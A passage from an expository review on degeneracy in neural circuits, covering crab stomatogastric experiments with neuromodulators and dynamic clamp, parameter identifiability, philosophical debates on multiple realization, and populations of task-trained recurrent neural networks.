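CCAP opens the modulator-activated current in LG during both rhythms, so a difference in its target cannot explain the different results. The results may differ because LG's burst ends differently in the two rhythms. In the MCN1 rhythm, the burst ends when the modulator-activated current has decayed. CCAP adds more of that current, and LG cannot reduce the added part, so LG fires for longer. In the CabPK rhythm, the burst ends when the transient current inactivates, which CCAP does not prevent. CCAP's extra depolarization probably helps LG fire sooner after Int1's inhibition, which shortens retraction. This does not explain why CCAP does not also shorten retraction in the MCN1 rhythm.

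GPR, by contrast, has similar effects on the two rhythms but through different mechanisms. During the MCN1 rhythm, it inhibits MCN1's terminals, which slows the build-up of current in LG. This cannot explain its effect on the CabPK rhythm, which does not need MCN1. In Rodriguez's model of the CabPK rhythm, GPR prolonged retraction whether it inhibited LG, excited Int1, or did both.

An experimenter who tested only GPR would have had good reason to think the two rhythms shared a mechanism. Testing CCAP would have corrected the mistake, but the undisturbed rhythms do not indicate which test to choose. Powell and colleagues therefore urge caution in predicting how a circuit will respond when its physiology is not well known.

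They also distinguish this case from ordinary variation between crabs. Crabs share the same pyloric circuit but have different conductances, and they often respond alike unless a disturbance is extreme, such as a temperature high enough to crash the rhythm. The two gastric mill rhythms, by contrast, differ in which neurons and currents generate them. CCAP's effects therefore show how far responses can diverge between circuits with matching output, but don't establish how common such differences are between crabs.

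### Adding a known conductance to a living neuron

To study that question, experimenters can use the dynamic clamp to vary a few conductances at a time in real neurons. A computer repeatedly reads the cell's voltage, calculates the current and injects it, and it must do this fast enough to keep up with the cell. The system in *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* repeats the cycle 10,000 times a second, which is fast enough to follow a single spike.

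The current through an artificial synapse follows the same formula as in the circuit models. For an inhibitory synapse onto LP, *Short-term synaptic dynamics control the activity phase of neurons* sets the reversal potential to −80 mV. With a conductance of 100 nanosiemens, this synapse carries 3 nanoamperes out of the cell at −50 mV, 1 nanoampere at −70 mV and none at −80 mV. Injecting a fixed 3 nanoamperes would imitate the synapse poorly, because the current would be the same at every voltage and could drive the cell well below −80 mV.

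To connect two neurons, the computer makes the synaptic conductance in each depend on the voltage of the other. The neurons then inhibit each other even if they have no natural connection. The imitation is imperfect because the current enters at the cell body, while natural synapses are on the neuron's branches, and because the current doesn't carry calcium into the cell as some natural channels do.

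### Modulating two-cell circuits

Calabrese and Marder describe how Sharp and colleagues first used the technique to build alternating pairs from GM neurons. These cells work well for this because they are silent when isolated and fire steadily when depolarized, so the alternating bursts depend on what the experimenter adds.

Rachel Grashow, Ted Brookings and Eve Marder used such pairs to test modulators in *Reliable neuromodulation from circuits with variable underlying structure* (2009). They varied the strength of the artificial synapses and an artificial H conductance, and mapped which combinations made the two neurons alternate. They then repeated the mapping with serotonin or with oxotremorine, a drug that mimics one action of acetylcholine. A computer calculated the artificial synaptic and H currents, so the modulators could act only on the neurons' own channels.

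Each modulator had a consistent effect on average, and most circuits responded that way, but some did not. Morozova and colleagues, who later extended the work, describe the variability in individual responses as substantial. An average can hide these exceptions. If nine circuits speed up by 20 per cent and the tenth slows down by 40 per cent, the average is still a 14 per cent increase. "Reliable" in the title fairly describes the population, but it would mislead someone trying to predict how the tenth circuit would respond.

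The later experiments suggest a possible source of the exceptions. Pairs of GM neurons can alternate by release, in which the active neuron stops inhibiting the silent one, or by escape, in which the silent neuron becomes active despite the inhibition. Which one occurs depends on where the synaptic threshold lies within the neurons' voltage oscillation. Grashow and her co-authors used the same threshold in all their circuits, but GM neurons differ in resting voltage and excitability, so the same threshold does not always produce the same mechanism.

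Morozova and colleagues mapped ten circuits of each kind, varying both artificial conductances between 150 and 1,050 nanosiemens. Release circuits alternated over much of this range. Escape circuits alternated only when the two conductances were closely matched, because a neuron under strong inhibition needs a large H current to overcome it. A modulator that made the neurons slightly less excitable might therefore stop an escape circuit near the edge of the range in which it alternates, while a release circuit with the same artificial conductances kept alternating.

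At an intermediate threshold of −40 mV, the conductances determined the mechanism. More H conductance and weaker synapses favoured escape, and the reverse favoured release. Increasing the H conductance hardly changed the frequency at this threshold, although it speeds up a pure escape circuit and slows a pure release circuit. The same increase in H current could therefore have opposite effects in two circuits, or hardly change the frequency of either, even if the modulator acted on the channels in the same way in both.

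### Compensating for different neurons

In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) asked whether circuits built from dissimilar neurons could be made to produce the same output. They measured six properties of individual neurons of four types (DG, GM, LP and PD), including resistance, spike threshold and how fast the cell fired when they injected current. Within each type, these properties varied two- to sevenfold.

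They then connected each living neuron to the same simulated neuron so that the two inhibited each other. With seven synaptic strengths and seven values of artificial H conductance, they could make 49 circuits from each living neuron. Although the living neurons differed, each could produce similar circuit activity at some of these settings.

This is direct experimental support for the idea that synaptic and H conductances can make up for differences in a neuron's other properties. Earlier support came mainly from models. But the experimenters found the suitable settings by trying all 49, so the result does not show that a neuron could find them on its own. Matching the circuits' outputs before adding a modulator also does not ensure that they will match afterwards.

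### A peptide that makes LP neurons more alike

Modulators might also be dependable because they reduce some of the differences between animals. In 2022, Schneider and colleagues tested this on LP neurons from 16 crabs. They cut off the natural modulators, blocked most of LP's synaptic inputs with a drug, and silenced the rest by holding the PD neurons at a low voltage. They measured how LP responded to injected current, first without peptides and then in a saturating dose of proctolin (1 micromolar). In a final test, they replaced half of the proctolin with CCAP, which activates the same current as proctolin.

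To compare cells, they fitted each neuron's firing rate $f$ at an injected current $I$ with the curve

$$f(I) = a\,(I - I_0)^b,$$

where $I_0$ is the current at which the cell starts to fire, $a$ is its firing rate 1 nanoampere above that point, and $b$ describes how quickly the curve flattens. They also measured how the cell rebounded after they released it from a period of low voltage. Proctolin reduced the variability of every one of these measures. Swapping half of it for CCAP brought no consistent further reduction.

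The currents remained as variable as before, so the neurons fired more similarly without their conductances becoming more similar. Part of the effect also comes from how the researchers measured variability. For $a$ they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Proctolin raised the mean of $a$ from 10.3 to 14.9 spikes per second and left the standard deviation about the same. The rise in the mean alone lowers the coefficient by 31 per cent. For other measures, such as $I_0$ and $b$, the standard deviation did fall.

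Four of the neurons did not fire in the tests without peptides, and the researchers replaced their results from those tests with results from neurons in a separate control group. This substitution probably made the untreated neurons look more alike than they were, so it is unlikely to have created the effect.

### Why extra excitation can hide differences

Using families of model neurons, Schneider and colleagues identified two ways in which a modulator could have this effect. One is saturation, in which extra excitation makes the cells' firing rates more similar, but only if the cells have roughly the same maximum rate. The other is that a fixed amount of excitatory conductance can excite a sluggish neuron more than an excitable one, which doesn't require a shared maximum.

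The simplest of their models shows the second effect. It treats the neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires when its voltage reaches −40 mV and then resets to −80 mV. With a leak conductance $g_L$ that reverses at −60 mV and a modulatory conductance $g_M$ that reverses at +10 mV, an injected current $I$ drives the voltage towards

$$V_\infty = \frac{I - 60\,g_L + 10\,g_M}{g_L + g_M},$$

and the firing rate is

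$$f = \left[\frac{C}{g_L + g_M}\,\ln\frac{V_\infty + 80}{V_\infty + 40}\right]^{-1},$$

where $C$ is the capacitance, 0.1 microfarads. If $V_\infty$ stays below −40 mV, the cell is silent. The model's leaks range from 0.05 to 0.2 microsiemens. The table gives the firing rates at these two extremes, in spikes per second.

| Injected current | Modulatory conductance | Cell with the smallest leak | Cell with the largest leak |
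|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nA | None | 0.72 | Silent |
| 3 nA | 0.2 μS | 4.12 | 3.92 |
| 10 nA | None | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| 10 nA | 0.2 μS | 5.91 | 5.77 |

At 3 nanoamperes, the modulator makes a silent cell and an active cell fire at nearly the same rate, even though their leaks still differ fourfold. At 10 nanoamperes, both cells already fire at similar rates, and the modulator barely changes the difference between them. In this model, the modulator makes neurons more alike mainly when some of them are near or below their firing threshold. Real LP neurons are often near or below threshold without modulators, since isolated cells were usually silent until proctolin made them fire steadily.

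### Several peptides at a moderate dose

A living ganglion receives many modulators at once, so Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, asked whether a mixture of peptides would make whole pyloric rhythms more alike across animals than a single peptide does. They decentralized ganglia from 15 crabs and applied proctolin alone, then proctolin with CCAP, then proctolin, CCAP and RPCH together. They kept the total peptide concentration constant, so each peptide in the last mixture was at a third of that concentration.

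Decentralization roughly doubled the coefficient of variation of the rhythm's frequency. What the peptides did about this depended on the dose:

| Total concentration | Effect of adding more kinds of peptide |
|---|---|
| 1 nanomolar | No consistent change in variability |
| 30 nanomolar | Variability of frequency and phases fell with each added peptide |
| 1 micromolar | One peptide already reduced variability, and a second added nothing consistent |

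At 30 nanomolar, the variability of the frequency moved back towards its level before decentralization, then rose again when the peptides were washed out, so gradual drift over the experiment is an unlikely explanation. The team repeated the 30-nanomolar test in 25 other crabs and found the same pattern for most measures. The pattern was less consistent for the firing of individual neurons, and adding peptides did not steadily reduce the variability of PD's spikes in either group. The mixtures also had no consistent effect on how much one crab's rhythm varied from cycle to cycle, so they acted on the differences between crabs and did not simply make each rhythm steadier.

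The proposed reason is that crabs differ in their numbers of receptors. A crab with few proctolin receptors responds weakly to proctolin but may have plenty of receptors for CCAP. If a neuron's response is the average of its responses to $n$ peptides, and the receptor numbers vary independently with a coefficient of variation $c$, the response varies by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $c$ is 40 per cent, three peptides would reduce the variation to 23 per cent. At very low doses, small differences in sensitivity can determine whether a neuron responds at all, and at saturating doses the other peptides can add little to the response to the first. This would explain why the reduction in variation appears at a middle dose.

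However, isolated LP neurons do not behave as this argument predicts. LP has receptors for all three peptides, so averaging should make its responses more uniform. When Schneider and colleagues tested isolated LP neurons at about the same middle dose, a single peptide reduced most kinds of variability, but adding others did not consistently reduce it further. They conclude that the effect of mixtures probably arises from interactions within the circuit, but they did not identify which ones.

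Keeping the total concentration constant also does not keep the total effect constant. In the simplest binding curve, a peptide at concentration $d$ occupies a fraction $d/(d+K)$ of its receptors. One peptide at $d = K$ therefore occupies half of its receptors, two peptides at $K/2$ each occupy a third of theirs, and three at $K/3$ each occupy a quarter. If all the receptors activate the same current equally well, the combined effect rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and then to 0.75. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that concentration does not explain the effect of mixtures. The average frequency became statistically similar to its original value only with all three peptides at the middle dose, which suggests that the mixtures did drive the circuit harder. A higher average also lowers the coefficient of variation if the standard deviation stays the same. This cannot explain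 the lower variability of the phases, which the researchers measured without dividing by a mean. Stronger excitation might still have made the phases more regular, as it did at the highest dose.

The order of the mixtures adds another difficulty. CCAP and RPCH act on fewer types of neuron than proctolin does, so replacing some of the proctolin with them increases the number of peptides and also shifts excitation towards their targets, AB and LP. Either change could explain the results, because the team never gave CCAP or RPCH alone in these experiments.

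The size of the reduction is uncertain too. The significance tests compared averages, and each condition has only one estimate of variability. A standard deviation estimated from 15 crabs has a standard error of roughly 19 per cent even if the data follow a bell curve ($1/\sqrt{2 \times 14}$), so a modest drop from one mixture to the next could be chance. The whole pattern is unlikely to be chance, because it was repeated in other crabs. Applying each peptide alone, at a dose that opens as much current as the mixture does, would show whether the variety of peptides, rather than the amount of current, makes crabs more alike.

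## What degeneracy means for explaining a circuit

Researchers use the word degeneracy for three different claims: many animals can share a behaviour although their parts differ, one animal can produce a behaviour in several ways, and several descriptions of one animal can fit the same recordings. All three make a circuit harder to explain, but only the third directly challenges the idea that a researcher could find a single correct explanation.

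### Variation, alternative routes and ambiguous evidence

In some crabs, most of the inhibition that delays LP comes from the PD neurons, and in others most of it comes from AB. This variation does not make any one crab harder to explain, because each crab has a definite mixture of the two that an experimenter can measure.

A single ganglion can also produce the same behaviour in more than one way. MCN1 firing and CabPK in the dish produce the same gastric mill rhythm through different mechanisms, so each case needs its own explanation. An experimenter can tell which mechanism is operating by removing AB's inhibition of Int1, which stops only the CabPK rhythm.

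Routes that operate at the same time are harder to separate. PD inhibits IC directly and also affects it through LP, which is electrically coupled to IC. If an experimenter blocks one route and IC's firing hardly changes, the other route may have compensated. Removing one route at a time could therefore make each look unimportant, even though the correct explanation would include both.

Ambiguous evidence is a different problem from degeneracy. Gonçalves and colleagues found very different sets of conductances that matched the same recording from one crab. The crab had only one set when it produced that rhythm, and we can't tell from the recording which it was.

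None of these claims implies the others. One recording could still fit many models if all crabs had identical conductances, and a laboratory that measured every conductance in two very different crabs would have no ambiguity about either. In practice, variation makes ambiguity harder to remove. Nobody can measure everything in one crab, so experimenters fill the gaps with values from other crabs, which may be wrong for the crab they are trying to explain.

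### When a recording can identify the parameters

Suppose that $y(t;\theta)$ is the recording that a model with parameters $\theta$ would give in a particular experiment, with no noise. The parameters are *structurally identifiable* in that experiment if

$$y(t;\theta) = y(t;\theta') \text{ for all } t \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'.$$

In words, no two parameter sets give exactly the same recording. The membrane equation fails this test if the experimenter records only voltage. If a neuron's channels respond only to voltage, doubling its capacitance and all its conductances, including the synaptic ones, doubles both sides of the equation and leaves the voltage trace unchanged. At best, the experimenter can infer the ratio of each conductance to the capacitance. A longer recording would not help, but injecting a known current would, because the same current has half as much effect on the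 doubled neuron.

*Practical identifiability* concerns what an experimenter can learn from a limited amount of noisy data. If a parameter changes a measurement by $s$ per unit, and the measurement has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $n$ independent repeats give the parameter a standard error of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}},$$

even when the experimenter already knows all the other parameters. Suppose that raising a conductance by 10 per cent moves LP's phase by 0.001, and that the phase varies from cycle to cycle by 0.01. The standard error is then 100 per cent after one cycle and 10 per cent after 100 cycles. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take 10,000 cycles, or nearly three hours at one cycle a second, and the conductance might drift in that time. (These numbers are invented.)

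A model can predict a neuron's activity well without identifying what produces it. In *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents in a small neural circuit*, Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on two living GM neurons. They used a dynamic clamp to make the neurons inhibit each other, so they knew the true synaptic currents. They injected a noisy current into each neuron to make the recordings more informative. Then they trained a model on the voltages and the noisy currents, but not the synaptic currents.

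Burghi and colleagues modeled each neuron with two artificial neural networks, one to calculate the current through the cell's own channels (the intrinsic current) and one to calculate the synaptic current. They trained the model with two methods and scored its predicted spikes on data it had not seen, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The two trained models scored about 0.73 and 0.80. Both got the size and timing of the synaptic currents roughly right but the shape of one of these currents wrong, because the model's intrinsic current was supplying part of the real synaptic current.

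The model's equations show how this could happen. Voltage depends on the total current, and both networks receive the neuron's own voltage, $v$, as an input. For any function $h$,

$$I_{int} + I_{syn} = \bigl(I_{int} + h(v)\bigr) + \bigl(I_{syn} - h(v)\bigr).$$

The networks can therefore divide the total in many ways without changing the predicted voltage. This is a failure of structural identifiability, so more recordings of the same kind would not fix it.

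Burghi and colleagues then added biological constraints to the model. They required the synaptic current to equal a conductance times the difference between the membrane voltage and a known reversal potential, with the conductance rising as the partner neuron's voltage rose. This recovered the shape of the first synaptic current, left a small error in the second and gave a prediction score of about 0.75. The earlier model, which scored 0.80, predicted voltage better but described the synapses less accurately. The test covers only one pair of neurons, and the researchers chose the reversal potential themselves, whereas in a natural circuit they would have to measure it.

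### What a complete wiring diagram leaves open

Doubts about explaining these circuits are older than the evidence for degeneracy. In *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, Selverston (1980) doubted that the methods of the time would ever fully explain any but the simplest of these circuits. He thought the main obstacle was that researchers could not find and describe all the neurons involved. He also complained that they tended to invent explanations after the fact, which usually turned out to be wrong. He thought models had not helped much, mainly because experimenters had provided poor and incomplete data.

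Selverston proposed to identify and characterize every neuron, establish the connections, and then analyse how the synapses behave and interact. For the STG, researchers have largely done the first two steps. His plan does not include repeating the work in each animal or modulatory state, so its results could lead to wrong predictions for another crab, or for the same crab after a meal.

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how little a wiring diagram can reveal by itself. Researchers published a nearly complete map of its 302 neurons in the 1980s. The worm moves forward when its PLM sensory neurons detect a touch on the tail. These neurons make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but only one class, which receives four of those synapses, is essential for the response. Nobody could have identified those four by counting synapses. Another sensory neuron, ADL, drives the worm away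 from a pheromone through its chemical synapses and helps attract it to the same pheromone through its gap junctions.

In 2013 Marder and Cori Bargmann, who studies *C. elegans*, asked what information researchers would need beyond wiring maps. More than a decade later, fruit fly wiring data still lacked some basic information, such as which connections excite and which inhibit, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Even with those details, the map would leave out the neurons' ion channels and the neuromodulators present.

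### One crab, a family of models or a shared mechanism

Suppose that two crabs resemble the extremes in the synaptic measurements. A researcher can describe the timing of their LP neurons at three levels:

| Level | Crab A | Crab B |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | PD, LP, PY, with LP slightly later | PD, LP, PY, with LP slightly earlier |
| Cell roles | The pacemaker inhibits LP, which rebounds before PY | The same |
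| Conductances | Most of the inhibition is slow and comes from PD | Most of the inhibition is fast and comes from AB |

Marder and Taylor, in *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks* (2011), recommend building a population of models that matches the population of animals, instead of one generic model. Such a population would include models of both crabs. It could show how the two synapses trade off against each other, which a single average model would hide. It could also predict how often a drug that blocks glutamate synapses, the kind that AB makes, would greatly advance LP's firing. But we could not use it to tell whether the crab in the dish was A or B.

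A family of models that represents 100 crabs also differs from one that represents 100 guesses about a single crab, even if the models are the same. Measuring a synapse in one crab might rule out most of the guesses about that crab, but it would add only one case to what is known about the population.

Marder also suggests, in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (2018), that each animal, at any moment in its life, has found a different solution. If so, a full explanation would apply to only one crab at one time. That seems right for the conductances, but an explanation that stopped there would not show why the same firing order appears in nearly every healthy crab.

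One could reply that the middle row of the table is the real explanation of that regularity. That row correctly predicts that prolonging the pacemaker's burst will delay LP in either crab. It does not predict the effect of the glutamate blocker, which would remove most of LP's inhibition in crab B but leave most of it in crab A.

The dispute becomes easier to settle if the researcher first lists the experiments that the explanation should cover. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be a coarse description of a circuit with parameters $\theta$, and let $y_e(\theta)$ be the circuit's output in experiment $e$. The description is detailed enough for a set of experiments if

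$$\phi(\theta) = \phi(\theta') \;\Rightarrow\; y_e(\theta) \approx y_e(\theta') \text{ for every } e \text{ in the set.}$$

The explanation "pacemaker, inhibition, rebound" fails this test once the set includes the glutamate blocker. A researcher might be able to repair it by adding one number, the share of LP's inhibition that comes from PD, rather than all 31 conductances.

The pairs of GM neurons that Morozova and colleagues built are a real example. Knowing only that two neurons inhibit each other doesn't let us predict what happens when the H conductance increases, because release circuits slow down and escape circuits speed up. Specifying whether the circuit works by release or escape makes the effect predictable. The researchers could specify this only because they had controlled the currents and knew the synaptic threshold.

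The shared-mechanism view fits the two gastric mill rhythms less well, because they already differ in the roles their cells play. AB's inhibition of Int1 is necessary for only one of them. A coarser description, in which LG and Int1 inhibit each other and alternate, covers both rhythms but does not predict their different responses to CCAP. Leaving out enough detail always yields a shared description, but whether that description still explains anything depends on what it can predict.

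### Whether more measurements would remove the degeneracy

A third view is that circuits look degenerate because researchers have measured too few outputs under too few conditions. For example, many of Tang and colleagues' model neurons failed under simulated warming, which leaves fewer candidate models.

Recording the same rhythm under more conditions is a slow way to identify a circuit. A perfectly regular pyloric rhythm provides six independent numbers, while the three-cell model has 31 unknown conductances. Each additional temperature adds six numbers, but varying the temperature also introduces 24 unknown temperature sensitivities. An experimenter would need ten temperatures to have more measurements (60) than unknowns (55). Even then, many of the measurements would be nearly redundant because the phases barely change with temperature. Full voltage traces contain more information than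 six numbers, and measuring the currents separately would help further.

Nowotny, Levi and Selverston report in *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach* that neurons varied more when isolated than in the intact circuit. The neurons' responses to perturbations seemed more consistent than their spontaneous activity. Measurements of isolated cells may therefore exaggerate how much differences between neurons matter in a working ganglion.

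The leech models of Günay and colleagues are another example. One set of intrinsic conductances could work for all six animals, but so could any of several other sets. The synaptic measurements made it unnecessary to assume that the neurons differed between animals, but did not identify the neurons' conductances.

More measurements can therefore reduce ambiguity about one animal, but real differences between animals will remain, and the measurements may even reveal more of them. Two crabs' rhythms may be nearly identical at 11°C but break down in different ways at 31°C. A supporter of the third view could then say that the crabs never had quite the same behaviour, and philosophers have had much the same argument about minds.

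### Multiple realization

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain cannot be identical to one kind of brain state, because animals with very different nervous systems, such as humans and octopuses, all seem to feel it. Philosophers call this *multiple realization*, meaning that different physical states can realize the same mental state. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to claim that sciences such as psychology do not reduce to physics.

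The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts an example from Zenon Pylyshyn that resembles the case for a shared pyloric mechanism. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be 1. A description of the pedestrian's neurons and muscles would miss this pattern, because another person could learn the emergency number and dial it through quite different physical events.

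According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the strongest versions of this view imply that cognitive science neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance. The STG is a poor example of such independence, because researchers needed measurements of synapses and channels to learn which coarse descriptions would predict a circuit's responses. The lower level can still be relevant to explaining a higher-level pattern even when different realizations share that pattern.

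David Lewis replied to Putnam that identities can hold within a limited domain. Pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can differ from week to week. Jaegwon Kim developed this into "local reductions", each applying to one type of physical structure, probably narrower than a species. For LP's timing, the domain might have to be a single crab, and a crab's conductances can change over time. Ned Block's objection to narrow domains applies here, because explanations that cover so little lose most of the generalizations that made them useful.

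Other critics, including William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, deny that multiple realization is common. Bechtel and Mundale argued in 1999 that the case for it depends on describing behaviour coarsely and brains in fine detail. If researchers described both in equal detail, they would find that differences between brains come with differences in behaviour. Figdor replies in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* (2010) that neuroscientists have their own, biologically based concept of multiple realization, which is degeneracy.

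Bechtel and Mundale's argument works fairly well for crabs A and B, because LP fires slightly later in crab A. It works less well for the two gastric mill rhythms, which matched in nearly everything the experimenters measured. A critic could say the rhythms differ by counting the response to CCAP as part of the behaviour. But if "the same behaviour" requires the same response to every possible experiment, different mechanisms can hardly ever produce the same behaviour, and the argument no longer depends on evidence about brains.

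Lawrence Shapiro instead asked whether the realizations differ in a way that affects how they do the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one count as the same realization, because both are rigid enough to pull a cork in the same way. By this standard, the two gastric mill rhythms are a good example of multiple realization, since LG's burst ends for a different reason in each. Crabs A and B are closer to the two corkscrews, because their LP neurons both rebound from inhibition, although the inhibition comes from a different mixture of synapses in each crab.

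## Networks trained repeatedly on the same task

Researchers can train an artificial network on the same task hundreds of times, changing only the random values it starts from. If each trained network counts as a separate animal, they have a population in which they know the strength of every connection, whereas nobody has such complete data for even two crabs.

### Recurrent networks and gradient descent

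A *recurrent neural network* consists of simple units that keep influencing one another over time. Each unit's activity is a single number. At every time step, a unit adds up the activities of the units connected to it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, along with any input from outside. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the common form

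$$h_t = \tanh\left(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b\right).$$

Here $h_t$ lists the units' activities at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input and $b$ gives each unit a constant offset. $W_h$ contains the weights between units, and $W_x$ contains the weights from the input. The tanh function keeps every activity between −1 and 1. Another set of weights combines the activities into the network's output. A network of 128 units, their usual size, has 16,384 weights in $W_h$ alone, while the pyloric model of Fournier and colleagues has 34 maximal conductances.

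Training starts from random weights. A *loss* measures how far the output is from the target, usually as the average squared error. *Gradient descent* reduces the loss by changing every weight $\theta$ a little, many times over:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If raising a weight would raise the loss, the step lowers that weight. One weight affects the output at many later time steps, so the training program traces the error back through the whole trial, a method called backpropagation through time.

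A network's final weights depend on its starting weights. With thousands of weights and few requirements, many neighbouring settings solve the task, and training stops soon after it reaches one of them. Solutions can also form separate groups. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, show this with a network of two units. In their simplest version, each step multiplies the state by a two-by-two matrix $W$, and the network has to get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. A matrix that rotates the state by 45° does this, and so does one that rotates it by 225°, because two such turns make a full circle plus 90°. Averaging two working networks can fail, just as averaging model neurons did. Here the second matrix is $-W$, so the average of the two is a matrix of zeros, which sets the state to zero.

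Turner and colleagues then trained 10,000 two-unit tanh networks to reach (0, 1) at time 10. Some settled near the target, some kept circling and passed it at time 10, and some passed through it once and then decayed to zero. The loss depended only on the state at time 10, so it did not favour any of these behaviours.

### Differences that don't matter

Two networks can have different weights just because their units are in a different order. Swapping units 5 and 9, along with all their connections, changes the weight matrix but not what the network does. A network of 128 units has about $10^{215}$ possible orderings. Crab researchers avoid this problem because they can identify each neuron by the muscle it serves. Artificial units can't be identified this way, so before comparing two matrices, researchers look for the ordering that makes them match best.

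Tanh networks can also differ harmlessly in the signs of their parameters. Since $\tanh(-a) = -\tanh(a)$, reversing the signs of a unit's offset and of all its connections with other units, the input and the output doesn't change the network's output.

Rescaling a network's weights can also look harmless. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Its output is the same with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. But gradient descent changes the product $ab$ at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 in the first network and about 100 in the second. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, built two recurrent networks that differed in a similar way. The networks had identical activity and output, even with noisy input. When both then trained on a task, only one network's loss stalled for a while. Such a difference matters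 if the network will go on learning.

### Universal solutions or several kinds

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four designs and various sizes and settings. In one task, a network receives pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the latest pulse on each. Networks stored the eight possible combinations as *fixed points*, patterns of activity that persist until the next pulse arrives. The overall shape of the activity depended on the network's design, but the fixed points and the routes between them were much the same across designs. The researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10 per cent of the total, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was.

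Turner and colleagues found more variety when they trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, a network receives two pulses and must respond after an interval equal to the gap between them. Some networks in effect counted down from the longest gap in their training, so they responded before the second pulse if it came very late. Others settled into a repeating cycle after the first pulse. Four types of solution accounted for 93 per cent of the networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures among networks trained on one task.

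Turner and colleagues suspect that their results differed from the earlier ones because the tasks differed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used tasks that require a meaningful output at every moment, whereas the tasks in the newer study require one only at the end of a trial. This would leave the activity before the response freer to vary.

### What makes networks more or less alike

Huang and colleagues used 3,400 networks to test the influence of the task and the training method more systematically. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights. The four tasks were remembering pulses, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and tracking position from speed and direction. They stopped training each network shortly after its error fell below a fixed threshold, so the networks in each comparison performed about equally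 well.

The researchers compared the networks' behaviour by doubling the delay or the whole trial from its training length and calculating the standard deviation of the networks' errors. By this measure, two networks with equally large errors count as alike, even if they go wrong in different ways.

To compare dynamics, the researchers fitted a matrix for each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. They then rotated one network's matrix to match another's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. Two samples of activity from the same network gave distances about a tenth as large as those between networks, so sampling variation explains little of the difference between networks.

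For the weights, they used

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \left\lVert W_1 - P^{\top} W_2 P \right\rVert,$$

where $P$ runs over all the ways of reordering the units, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The measure ignores renumbering but not sign reversals, so it can assign a large distance to two networks that do exactly the same thing.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
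|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that simplifies the weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening a delay or requiring an extra output. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had predicted that harder tasks would leave fewer solutions, which they called the Contravariance Principle. Prinz and her co-authors had suspected much the same of their pyloric models. On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics became more alike, as the principle predicts, but their weights became more different. Huang and colleagues think this is partly because harder tasks move the weights further from their random starting values. The measured distance between networks' weights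 also grows when the weights are larger, so some of the increase may come from their size rather than from more varied arrangements.

*Feature learning* is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on its initial random patterns. Huang and colleagues controlled it with a scaling factor. They held this factor constant when varying network size because larger networks otherwise tend to change less during training, which can make their dynamics less alike.

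Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but made their errors on longer trials larger and more varied. The researchers suspect the networks had adapted too closely to the training trials. Similarly, crab ganglia can produce matching rhythms at 11°C but fail in different ways at 31°C.

The effects on dynamics and weights also appeared in a task with chaotic activity. However, a measure that compares patterns of activity, but not how they change over time, did not show the same trends.

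### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Repeated training can also suggest that a task has only one solution. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, starting from different random weights at four scales. On each task, all 40 networks reached essentially the same solution, based on fixed points. In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) call this tendency toward simple structures, which networks also reuse across tasks, a *simplicity bias*.

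To find other solutions, Qian and Pehlevan trained a new network with an additional penalty:

$$L' = L + \lambda S,$$

where $S$ measures how well linear combinations of the new network's activity predict a standard network's activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The direction of prediction matters. If the penalty had depended on how well the standard network predicted the new one, the new network could have kept the standard solution and lowered its penalty by adding a lot of irrelevant activity. The researchers excluded the part of the activity that directly drives the output, because any two networks that solve the task must share it. They then trained a second alternative, with penalties for resembling either of the first two networks.

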